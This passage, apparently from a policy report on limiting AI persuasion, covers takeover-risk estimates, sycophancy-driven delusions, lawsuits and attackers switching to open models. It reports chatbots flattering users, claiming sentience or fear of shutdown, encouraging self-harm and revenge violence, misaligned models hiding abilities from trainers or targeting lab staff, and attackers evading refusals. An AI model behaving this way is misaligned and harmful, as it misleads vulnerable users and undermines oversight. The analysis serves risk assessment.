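| Companion | About half of people bond with it over some months, and it sways their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | About half of people rely on its advice where they cannot check the answer, and let it filter their information | 30% |

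Barnes called these "very made-up numbers". The assistant looks the closest of the three to how people already use chatbots. The campaign for GPT-4o shows that some people bond with a model, but a few thousand accounts are far fewer than half of its users.

As she acknowledged, her training method has a weakness, because what people say right after a conversation may not reflect what they later believe or do. Anyone training a model to build a political movement would have to wait years to find out whether it had worked. So AI could improve quickly at the short conversations it already wins while making slow progress towards Linch's superhuman tier. Readers of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* raised a related doubt. One of them expects AI to surpass humans in mathematics long before persuasion, because evolution selected strongly for our ability to persuade each other and hardly at all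 for mathematical ability.

### What a limit would leave in place

Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find an action that is in their interests and show them the evidence. A persuader who knows what many people want can arrange trades among them and take a share of the benefit, much as a market maker profits by trading with both buyers and sellers of shares.

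Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who became the Democratic leader in the US Senate when the post carried almost no formal authority. Senators' committee seats reflected their seniority more than their preferences. Johnson considered trades across all 203 seats, persuaded senators to swap, and made sure they knew they had him to thank. He became immensely powerful, although many senators disliked and distrusted him.

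An AI could do this for far more people, without deceiving any of them. Each person might be better off accepting a deal, yet wish the AI were not becoming so powerful. A person who refused would lose the whole benefit and hardly slow the AI down, since everyone else would go on dealing with it. Neither a ban on manipulation nor a truth constraint would prevent this kind of influence.

Binder suggests that competition may help, because rival AI systems would have to offer better terms, and a person might have their own AI to compare the offers. But a system with a small lead could use its gains to find even better deals and pull further ahead.

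Binder's argument weakens the case for banning manipulation but doesn't defeat it. A system that persuades only by offering good deals is easier to oversee than one that also lies, because it has to deliver what it promises, and people can inspect what it offers and count what it receives. Johnson also depended on knowing what every senator wanted, so restricting how much an AI can learn and remember about people might reduce this sort of power more than any rule about the arguments it can make.

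Limits on behaviour also leave the skill in place, and developers cannot rely on a misaligned system to keep refusing to use it when its own aims are at stake. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* makes the same point about training models to seek the truth, arguing that a model already trying to convince people of something false has evidently not learned to do so. Removing the skill would be more reliable, but honest users would lose access to it too.

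Developers could at least avoid making models more persuasive. Barnes advised them not to train models on naive customer feedback, because such feedback rewards telling people what they want to hear. Developers can follow this advice whether or not the model cooperates.

### Models inside the laboratory

A developer's newest system is probably the one most likely to be dangerous, and the developer's own staff use it first. The model that broke into Hugging Face during testing had not been released. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* predicts that a persuasive system would first target the heads of AI companies, because they are inclined to believe AI will turn out well and because their products reach so many people.

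Most existing limits on AI persuasion would not protect laboratory staff. Usage rules and vetting apply to customers, and disclosure tells staff only what they already know. Google's safeguards against manipulation are due before a model's public release, but its staff may have worked with the model for months by then.

A limit trained into a model would also apply inside the laboratory, if the developer added it before staff began to use the model. Developers could also extend their usage rules to their own employees. But they have a reason not to weaken a model that helps with their research, and a team that double-checks all of its AI's output will work more slowly than one that trusts it.

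### Mistaken beliefs about AI itself

Persuasion could do serious harm without an AI takeover. Linch worries that it could leave people with false beliefs that make them worse at managing the arrival of superhuman AI, or lock in preferences that they would have abandoned after reflection. The public might believe that a dangerous system was safe, or officials might reject a precaution they needed. Barnes came to think that the greater danger may be a world that has solved alignment in a narrow sense but cannot stop persuasive AI from distorting how people think.

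In one of her scenarios, companies use companion chatbots to turn the public against regulation, and each chatbot tells its user that it is afraid of being modified or shut down. A reader tried a version of this by asking GPT-3 for its opinion of a bill to stop chatbots from persuading people. In five attempts, the model supported the bill twice, opposed it twice and gave a confused answer once. So GPT-3 had no consistent position in 2021, but a company could easily give a modern chatbot a consistent position.

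People already run covert campaigns about AI policy. Tadepalli cites an investigation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which found hundreds of fake accounts arguing against export controls and for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. He doubts the accounts changed anyone's mind. Another of Barnes's readers had warned that by 2026 AI might double the effect of propaganda and cut the cost of censorship a hundredfold. The 2026 midterms showed no sign of propaganda doubling in effect, though they aren't evidence about censorship in authoritarian states.

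Slow influence could also come from a model that nobody had instructed to persuade. Tomaino and his colleagues began their research by asking whether AI's biases could eventually become ours. If the most popular chatbots all understated the risks of AI, even by an accident of training, millions of users might pick up the same mistake.

However, persuasive AI can help people who want to warn the public. A scientist who thinks a new model is dangerous may have only ten minutes to explain why to a minister, and a chatbot could help her do it well. The essay about the politician and his adviser proposes that competing AI systems catch each other's lies and report them convincingly to humans. A general limit on persuasive skill would make those reports less convincing, but it might weaken the lying system less, because a misaligned model could hide some of its ability from the people who train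 it.

Warnings only help if people are willing to listen. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* quotes Wei Dai, who imagined a program that could produce the most convincing argument for any conclusion and any audience. If such a program existed, it would be risky to take arguments at face value, and people might stop listening to them, including sound ones about AI. Dishonest persuasion could then do lasting damage to honest persuasion, which is a reason to restrict manipulation but not other persuasion.

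### Putting numbers on the protection

An assessor can write the reduction in the risk of a takeover as a product:

reduction = *R* × *s* × *w* × *b*

*R* is the chance that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe if nobody adopts the limit. *s* is the share of such catastrophes that depend on persuasion, *w* is the share of these that the limit would prevent if it applied to the system responsible, and *b* is the chance that it does apply.

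According to Mowshowitz, Christiano puts *R* as high as 50 per cent if developers press ahead as fast as they can. Many people would put it below 1 per cent. For *s*, Barnes suggested that about a quarter of the catastrophes might significantly involve persuasion across a whole society. The share that could not happen without persuasion may be smaller, although her figure leaves out attempts to persuade just a few people in a laboratory. Nobody has measured *w* or *b*, so the table uses invented values.

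| Assessor | *R* | *s* | *w* | *b* | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 1% | 5% | 5% | 20% | 1 in 200,000 |
| In between | 10% | 25% | 10% | 50% | 1 in 800 |
| Worried | 50% | 50% | 30% | 80% | 1 in 17 |

The highest result is 12,000 times the lowest, and no experiment available today could show which is closer to the truth. *R* and *s* are matters of judgement, and both depend on whether AI masters research or persuasion first.

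Researchers could learn something about *w* by comparing a limited model with an unlimited one on long tasks, such as winning a colleague's trust over several weeks, and then checking how easily retraining restores the lost skill. These tests would show how much the limit weakened the model, but not how many catastrophes it would prevent. *w* could even be negative if the limit did more to weaken the systems that expose lies than the systems that tell them.

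The slower danger needs a separate estimate and is easier to study. Researchers could randomly assign people to different chatbots for eight weeks, as Kalla did, and measure their beliefs about AI before and after.

*b* is the easiest of the four to establish, because it depends mainly on which models and users a rule covers. A ban on political campaigning by customers, for example, has a *b* of almost zero for a takeover that begins with a developer's own staff, so it gives almost no protection against that kind of takeover, even if an assessor puts *R* at 50 per cent.

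## Checking whether persuasion or flattery harmed chatbot users

Some harm from chatbots has already happened. Families blame ChatGPT for suicides, and hundreds of people have come to believe plainly false things during long conversations with a chatbot. A persuasion limit can prevent only whatever part of this harm the model's persuasion caused.

Two lawsuits from 2026 allege that ChatGPT harmed users in different ways. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medicine that was keeping her alive. If they are right, she died because of bad medical advice, and a model that was poor at persuasion could have written the same schedule. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man with bipolar disorder who shared his delusions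 with ChatGPT and alleges that it deepened them and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Because he brought the delusions to the conversation, the chatbot may have harmed him largely by agreeing. An assessor has to ask what the model did in each case and whether the proposed limit would have stopped it.

### How a model learns to agree

Sycophancy can arise even if no developer wants it. During post-training, the developer has the model answer many prompts, then scores each answer. These scores, called reward signals, measure things like whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Training then makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that scored well.

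Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he should leave his job to sell candles. One answer praises his courage, and another calculates that he would have to sell 900 candles a month to pay his rent. If users give more thumbs-up to answers like the first, training on those ratings makes the model write more of them, until it praises bad plans as readily as good ones.

People seem to prefer agreement. In experiments on personal conflicts reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9 per cent higher in quality than answers that did not take their side. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

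OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

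OpenAI's checks missed the problem. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and went ahead. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on the same preference for agreement that had helped cause the problem.

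A mistake of this kind reaches many people quickly. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the update, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

### Delusions, deaths and lawsuits

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of almost 300 cases of delusion documented by the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. It also cites reports linking serious cases to at least 14 deaths. One of the best-known survivors is Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family. In another case, a woman waited for a soulmate who never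 came, according to CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*.

These counts include only people who came forward, so they cannot show how common the harm is. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study at one large medical centre where 61 per cent of the patients with such delusions were in their first episode of psychosis. A chatbot may have helped to bring on some of those episodes, but people falling ill for the first time may also be more likely to take their strange new ideas to a chatbot, because they have no earlier diagnosis to help them recognise those ideas as symptoms.

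The companies' figures measure use, not harm. Anthropic estimated that 2.9 per cent of conversations with Claude were for emotional support, advice or companionship. Some of these conversations probably help, because a randomised trial found that a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms in adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, compared with people on a waiting list.

Eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had sued in June (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). California followed in November, accusing the company of deceptive safety claims (KSBY, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). The eight states' main charge is also that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims. They cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged. OpenAI's account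 of the April update describes sycophancy as a side effect of seeking users' approval, which is consistent with a commercial motive but does not establish one.

### Who led whom in the conversations

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Most of the chats in which the model could be identified were with GPT-4o. Another model labelled the messages, and its labels matched those of the majority of human raters 78 per cent of the time.

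More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In 37.5 per cent, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had grand significance, and in 21 per cent it claimed or implied that it was sentient. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56 per cent of these cases and encouraged or assisted it in about 10 per cent. They did worse with the 82 messages about violence, discouraging it in only 17 per cent of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged it, 17 and 33 per cent. When one user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he thought they had killed his AI girlfriend, the chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and then take revenge.

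*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used almost the same set of messages to estimate who was influencing whom. Users endorsed a delusion in 15 per cent of their messages and chatbots in 29 per cent of theirs. In its statistical model, each such message makes later ones more likely, and its influence after *n* turns is *β* × 2^(−*n*/*h*), where *β* is the initial strength and *h* is the half-life, the number of turns it takes for the influence to halve. *β* is in log-odds, so an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7.

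| Influence of | Initial strength (*β*) | Half-life in turns (*h*) | Average influence across the chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message had a large effect on the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded almost immediately. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted longer. The chatbot's own earlier replies influenced it most, and once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep endorsing it. So the chatbot kept delusions going, although the user usually caused the sudden increases in delusional talk.

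A simpler statistical model, in which chatbots echo their users without influencing them, fitted the data much worse. But this evidence concerns the order of events, not their cause. A user whose illness was getting worse might have written more delusional messages whatever the chatbot replied, and Mehta and colleagues could not ethically run the experiment that would settle whether the replies had an effect.

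### Experiments on flattery

Cheng and colleagues could run experiments because they studied milder harm. They first collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged every writer to be in the wrong. On average, 11 leading models told the writer they were not at fault in 51 per cent of cases.

In the first of two experiments, 804 people imagined themselves in such a conflict and read either a sycophantic answer or one that agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model for eight rounds. On a seven-point scale, the people who got sycophantic answers rated themselves more in the right, by 2.0 points in the first experiment and 1.0 in the second. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship,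 by 1.5 and 0.5 points. The sycophantic answers mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain these differences.

Both experiments compared a flattering model with one that did not flatter, and neither included people who received no AI advice. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore have come from the non-flattering model persuading people that they had behaved badly. If so, that part of the difference shows a benefit of persuasion, and a limit that made that model less persuasive would have moved its users closer to the flattered group.

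*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, October 2026) compared the effects of argument and flattery in the same conversations. The researchers asked 616 British adults to rate feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Three groups then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. For one group, the researchers told the model to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough. For another, they told it to maintain that feminism had gone too far, and for the third they gave it no position. They never told it to persuade anyone. A control group recorded their own views without talking to an AI.

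Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the model was assigned that view, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it was assigned the opposite one. They moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough" when it had no assigned position. Between 87 and 98 per cent of the conversations in each group were sycophantic, but sycophancy had no detectable association with how far opinions moved. It was associated with people thinking the model agreed with them more, enjoying the conversation more and finding it more persuasive.

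This supports treating flattery and persuasive argument as separate things, but less strongly than it might seem, because the researchers did not assign sycophancy at random and only about 40 of the 452 conversations lacked it. An average could also miss the effect of flattery that hardened everyone's existing view, since the two camps would move in opposite directions. Frantzi and colleagues checked for this and found no clear sign of it. If anything, their estimate pointed the other way. But a ten-minute conversation about feminism may reveal little about how flattery affects someone who talks to a chatbot every night about a private revelation.

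### Whether agreement counts as persuasion

The argument for blaming flattery is that the influence ran from the user to the chatbot. A propagandist's chatbot tries to move people towards a set conclusion, whereas a sycophantic chatbot takes its conclusion from the user. If the same man had hoped to hear that his theory was mistaken, the sycophantic chatbot would have told him so.

Newer models offer some further support. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 extracts from real harmful conversations and had various models write the next reply. GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient, in 50 per cent of its replies, compared with 16 per cent for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 was also among the models that out-persuaded champion debaters, so OpenAI evidently reduced this behaviour without making its model unpersuasive. Delusional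 behaviour still appeared in about 70 per cent of Grok 4.20's replies, however, and adding 350 earlier messages to the conversation raised the rate at which replies failed to discourage self-harm from 30 to 41 per cent.

However, agreeing with people can change their beliefs in ways that matter. For example, someone might half suspect that her neighbours are watching her, then become certain after a chatbot agrees with her for a month. Chandra and colleagues simulated how this could happen even to a perfectly logical person.

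Their simulated user is unsure whether vaccines are safe. In each round she states a view, the chatbot reports one of two news items, and she adjusts her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. Vaccines are safe in the simulation, so each item has a 3/5 chance of pointing to safety and a 2/5 chance of pointing to danger. An impartial chatbot picks an item at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the view she has just stated, inventing it if necessary. Over 100 rounds, she almost never became 99 per cent sure that vaccines were dangerous when the chatbot was impartial, but she did half the time when it flattered her in every round.

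Forcing the chatbot to report only true items made this rarer but did not prevent it. If she says that vaccines are dangerous, the chance that at least one of the two items supports her is 1 − (3/5)² = 64 per cent, whereas an impartial chatbot would report a supporting item 40 per cent of the time. Suppose she believes in the danger with probability *p* and voices that belief equally often. If the chatbot flatters her every time, the chance that the next item supports the danger is 0.64*p* + 0.16(1 − *p*), which exceeds one half once *p* is above about 0.71. She then tends to hear more true evidence for the false belief than against it. Because she takes the chatbot to be impartial, each item supporting the danger multiplies the odds she gives it by 1.5. Twelve more items for the danger than against it would take her from even odds to 99 per cent.

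Warning the simulated user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped, but didn't fully protect her. A simulation cannot show how often this happens to real people, but it shows that a chatbot can delude someone without aiming to convince her of anything. That still counts as persuasion, but the user supplies the conclusion and the chatbot only has to find something that fits it. This takes hardly any persuasive skill, so making the model worse at argument would do little to stop it.

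In some cases, the chatbot seems to have led the user rather than followed. Torres increased his ketamine because the chatbot advised it. The father of Mathias Habib, who died at 15, told KQED that ChatGPT made his son believe that someone of his character was going to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*). He also counted 32 uses of the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" in three sessions. The theme became prominent, but we can't tell from the count whether Mathias or ChatGPT raised it.

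Getting a convinced person to act may also take persuasive skill that flattery does not require. In the petition experiments, AI systems collected most of their extra signatures from people who already supported the cause and only needed prompting. A chatbot that helps a deluded user plan his next step does something similar, with far worse consequences. A limit that stopped models from urging people into dangerous acts could prevent some of this harm, even if it did not affect how the delusion began.

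### How a limit could make the harm worse

A broader limit on persuasion could have the opposite effect. Suppose a developer trains its model never to press users to change their minds. A woman who has slept three hours a night for a week tells the model her neighbour's porch light is flashing messages to her. The model replies that this must feel very meaningful and asks what the messages say. She says they are telling her to leave tonight and drive north. The model says only she can know what they mean to her, and offers to help plan the route.

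A model free to argue might have used the same kind of persuasion that the nurse uses with the mother who fears the measles vaccine. It might have said that many porch lights have motion sensors, which a cat or a passing car can set off. When she objected that this was what the neighbour would want her to think, it could have suggested watching the street for ten minutes to see what moved before each flash. It could also have said that a week of bad sleep makes coincidences feel significant, and asked which friend she could ring before driving anywhere.

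Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective, even though it seems the obvious response. This suggests that a model needs more skill with users who have delusions, because a clumsy denial could end the conversation or make them more suspicious. Dialogue with AI has reduced belief in conspiracy theories, but most people who believe them are not ill, so the result may not carry over to psychosis.

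The danger depends on how the developer builds the limit. A rule against political campaigning would not affect the woman's conversation. Training a model to persuade as little as possible would be riskier, because a model can score well on the usual measurement by agreeing with users. If a user already rates her belief at 98 out of 100, flattery can raise that rating by at most 2 points, but talking her out of the belief could lower it much further. A developer who penalised every shift would penalise the helpful conversation most. This remains a prediction, because nobody has yet trained persuasive skill out of a model and checked whether it became more sycophantic.

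Lawsuits and support groups also record only the people chatbots harmed, not the people they helped. A man whom a chatbot talked out of a delusion has no reason to sue, and he may never mention it to anyone. Suppose a limit would prevent 10 of every 100 recorded harms by stopping models from introducing dangerous ideas or urging dangerous acts. If models now talk 15 people out of equally serious trouble for every 100 they harm, and the limit stopped that too, five more people would be harmed for every 100 harmed now.

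## Allowing for attackers who switch to open models

A limit gets no credit for harm that moves elsewhere through substitution, whether the attacker turns to another company's chatbot, a downloaded model or hired people. Suppose a limit blocks a group of attackers, a share *s* of them switch to something else, and those who switch keep a share *k* of their former effect. If they all do equal harm, then:

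share of harm prevented = 1 − *s* × *k*

If attackers can only switch to hired people, *k* is low. It was about a fifth for the campaign that had to replace its model with paid laypeople, so a limit would prevent about 80 per cent of the harm even if every attacker switched. If attackers can switch to an equally persuasive model, *k* is 1, and the limit prevents harm only when they give up instead of switching.

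### What a downloaded model can do

In the *Science* study, persuasion training made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model that can run on a good laptop, as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The training raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems that escape developers' safeguards, and they thought a better version of their method would probably increase persuasion further.

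The best commercial model, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved people by 11.8 points in another of the study's experiments. An attacker who switched from it to the small trained Llama would have kept roughly three-quarters of that effect.

The training also took resources that few fraudsters have. It relied on 56,283 recorded conversations, and at nine minutes each and £12 an hour, the participants' time alone would cost about £100,000. The researchers also used a version of GPT-4o, trained through OpenAI's service, to choose the small model's replies. OpenAI could refuse that service to a customer it distrusted.

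A smaller team has since had some success. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions. Persuasion training made texts from an open model of the same size change attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more. Texts from GPT-4 did no better than neutral ones. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and participants only read texts and did not talk with a model, so the result does not show that four academics can make a model as persuasive as a current chatbot.

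Training matters less now because the models that anyone can download have improved so much. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index of general ability on 3 December. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a proprietary model first reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other measures give longer delays. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average delay at four months for the first part of 2026, and in October estimated six to seven months for cyber skills. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on.

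Even ten months may be too short to protect anyone from persuasion. The contest in which AI out-persuaded champion debaters ended in May 2026, and no proprietary model reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on Raschka's index until September. So an attacker can now download a model that scores higher on that index than any model that beat the debaters.

But general ability is an imperfect guide to persuasion. In the *Science* study, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 were less persuasive than the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, even though both were probably much larger. Kimi K3.1 Pro could be more or less persuasive than its score suggests, and testing it in the same contest would be a good way to find out.

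Money is not much of an obstacle for an attacker who does no training. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported in September that the best open model cost 60 per cent as much to use as the leading closed one, and a 14-minute conversation already costs about 31 cents in computing. An attacker with a little technical skill can run a small model at home. A model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro needs expensive hardware, so most people would rent it from a hosting company, which may have its own usage rules. Running a small model or renting a large one is not difficult for an organised group, but either takes more effort than using ChatGPT.

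### Attackers who switched and attackers who stayed

The Russian network CopyCop runs its own models. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), the security company Recorded Future counted at least 300 websites that the network had set up that year, many of them posing as local newspapers. The company also found evidence that CopyCop writes its articles with versions of Llama 3 that have been modified to remove refusals. Russian military intelligence reportedly helped pay for the servers.

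Switching had a drawback for CopyCop. One "exclusive" about Russian plans to bomb Ukrainian cities ended with a note from the model saying the rewrite was meant to be clear and concise. Recorded Future thinks that removing refusals can make a model worse at following instructions, which leads to mistakes like this. Yet CopyCop's stories regularly spread across several platforms, reaching levels 3 and 4 on the Breakout Scale, higher than any operation in OpenAI's first report. Sympathetic influencers did much of the spreading, so CopyCop didn't need a model that wrote especially well.

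OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an attacker who carried on without ChatGPT after it refused to help. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked it to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. Two weeks after the refusal, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The wider programme employed hundreds of people and ran the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen on its own machines.

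The refusal therefore did not stop the campaign, but the campaign achieved very little. OpenAI found YouTube videos with at most four views, and the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts within days. Nobody can tell whether ChatGPT's help would have made the posts more popular, but OpenAI's comparison of several operations suggests it would not have. Some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, most likely because some of the accounts that posted them were more popular than others.

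Other attackers worked to keep using a mainstream chatbot. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but one group of Russian propagandists reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that another operation, probably Russian, came back after a ban and used ChatGPT to write video prompts that seemed meant for other companies' models. An attacker who returns under a new account has also escaped the limit, and is as effective as before.

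Some misusers seem so careless that a small obstacle would stop them. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers used ChatGPT to write emotionally manipulative messages and analyse their accounts. Some users admitted to being scam workers, for instance by giving their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice. People this careless might not bother to set up their own model, though their employers could do it for them.

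A limit on persuasion would still allow much of what these people do with a chatbot. A second Cambodian network, which posed as lawyers who recover stolen money, used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from its victims. A model that was bad at persuasion could still translate them. Closing the scammers' accounts would stop this use, at least until they opened new ones.

We can't use these cases to estimate what share of attackers switch. OpenAI sees only people who use its models, so its reports overstate how many attackers rely on ChatGPT. Researchers who look for self-hosted models have the opposite bias. The cases do show that some attackers use ChatGPT and others host their own models, and that well-funded state operations are the most able to switch.

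### Whether limits disarm defenders

A limit on AI persuasion could leave the public worse off if attackers switch to open models and defenders cannot. Health agencies, fact-checking organisations and election offices follow the developer's usage rules because they have lawyers and must protect their reputations, while troll farms ignore those rules. After the limit takes effect, a troll farm argues with voters through a downloaded model, and the election office has to reply with a chatbot that no longer argues well.

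This can happen only if defenders are unable to switch. They may legally download open-weight models too, and an American agency that does not want to depend on a Chinese model could use Ergo, though it would then be about six months behind. But a small public body, such as a county election office, may have one overworked technician and a list of approved software, and getting permission to run a new model could take longer than the election campaign.

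The argument also depends on what defenders use AI for, and much of their work doesn't involve persuading anyone. Recorded Future (2024) used generative AI extensively to analyse CopyCop's output, extracting its storylines from more text than analysts could easily read. A limit on persuasion need not affect that work. Platforms removed the accounts that attacked Takaichi, so nobody had to out-argue them. Recorded Future recommends exposing such networks publicly and says that debunking by fact-checkers still helps, but this is its analysts' judgement and was not tested in an experiment.

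Defenders might also do better by warning people early, or by asking family doctors to speak to them, than by answering each false claim. But in the bookshop experiment, warnings had no significant effect on what readers chose. Patients may trust their doctor more than any chatbot, but she still needs a good answer when they ask about a study they have read, and she may want a chatbot's help to prepare it. Counter-argument by AI has also worked against conspiracy theories, so defenders who gave it up would lose something useful.

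So the claim is most convincing when defenders have to persuade people, as a vaccination helpline does, and the developer has trained persuasive skill out of the model. It is weak for investigators. It is also weak as an objection to a truth constraint, which should hardly hinder a fact-checker. A ban on political campaigning would affect a health agency only if the developer interpreted "political" broadly.

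### Google's rule on comparable public models

Under its safety framework, Google may judge that releasing a model adds little risk if a rival's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, because an attacker could already have used that one. Google also weighs other factors, such as how well its own safeguards work and how often people have tried to misuse such models. It applies similar reasoning to security, since there is less point in guarding a model closely if thieves can get an equivalent more easily.

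One objection to discounting a model's risk because attackers could switch to another is that every company can do this at once. Suppose three companies have equally persuasive models, and 100 attackers don't care which one they use. If one company adds a limit, all 100 go to the other two and the limit prevents nothing. The same is true for each company, so each can correctly conclude that its own release adds no risk. But if all three added the limit together, the attackers would have to find something else or give up.

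Google's wording offers some protection against this, because it applies only when the other model has weaker safeguards. The company with the weakest safeguards therefore has no model to cite, but every other company can cite that company's model and may then relax its own safeguards until they are only slightly better. An open-weight model removes even this protection, because anyone can strip out its safeguards, so every company can cite the open model once that model has caught up.

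The objection is weaker if the comparison is with an open-weight model, because the companies could not solve the problem by acting together. No agreement between them would delete the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded. Governments could try to prevent future releases, but according to Mozilla, Washington debated and decided against a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026.

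A different weakness of the rule is that attackers do not treat all models as interchangeable. The Russian propagandists who used VPNs to reach ChatGPT could have downloaded a model instead. If many attackers use whichever chatbot is most familiar, a popular model with weak safeguards adds more risk than a comparison of capabilities would suggest. An assessor applying Google's rule should therefore consider which models attackers actually use as well as which they could use.

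Google acknowledges in its framework that its measures would effectively reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. This is a good argument for rules that bind every developer, but it doesn't justify a developer delaying its own protections until those rules exist.

### Three rates of switching

The table shows what happens when a limit blocks 100 attackers who together do 100 units of harm, and 30, 60 or 90 per cent of them switch to open models. All the figures are invented. In the second column, the attackers are equally harmful and lose no effect by switching. In the third, they keep 80 per cent of their effect, close to the trained Llama's effect relative to the best GPT-4o. In the last, they lose no effect, but the ten biggest attackers do 55 units of the harm and switch first, while each of the other 90 does half a unit.

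| Share who switch | Harm prevented, equal attackers | Harm prevented, replacement is 80% as effective | Harm prevented, biggest attackers switch first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70 | 76 | 35 |
| 60% | 40 | 52 | 20 |
| 90% | 10 | 28 | 5 |

When nearly everyone switches, a slightly worse open model raises the harm prevented from 10 units to 28. The last column shows that counting closed accounts can overstate the harm prevented. A developer could report that 70 per cent of the attackers it blocked had given up, and still have prevented only 35 per cent of the harm.

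The same calculation can include the effect of the limit on defenders. Let *r* be the share of harm that remains after attackers switch, and suppose that weaker defence increases this remaining harm by a fraction *g*. The limit then increases total harm if *r* × (1 + *g*) is greater than 1. If *g* is 10 per cent, this requires *r* to be above 91 per cent, which is true in only one of the table's nine cases, where 90 per cent of attackers switch and the biggest switch first. If *g* is 50 per cent, the limit increases harm in four of the nine. Nobody has measured *g*, but it is probably small where defenders mainly expose networks and remove accounts, and larger where they rely on conversation.

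For state operations like CopyCop, 90 per cent is a reasonable guess, because they have the staff and money to run their own models, and some already do. The rate for small-time fraudsters depends on how many companies adopt the limit. The man who sells apricot kernels may never learn to run a downloaded model, but if only one company limits its chatbot, he can use a rival's. If all the popular chatbots had the same limit, he would need technical skill or someone to sell him access to an unrestricted model, and the rate might fall to 30 or 60 per cent.

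## Estimating what teaching and health communication would lose

A limit on persuasion also affects nurses, teachers and health agencies, who are less likely than a troll farm to get around it. How much they would lose depends on how AI persuades. In the experiments on political opinions, the most persuasive strategies were mostly those that supplied the most checkable claims. If AI persuades mainly by supplying relevant facts quickly, a limit that makes it less persuasive will also make it worse at explaining.

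### One question answered three ways

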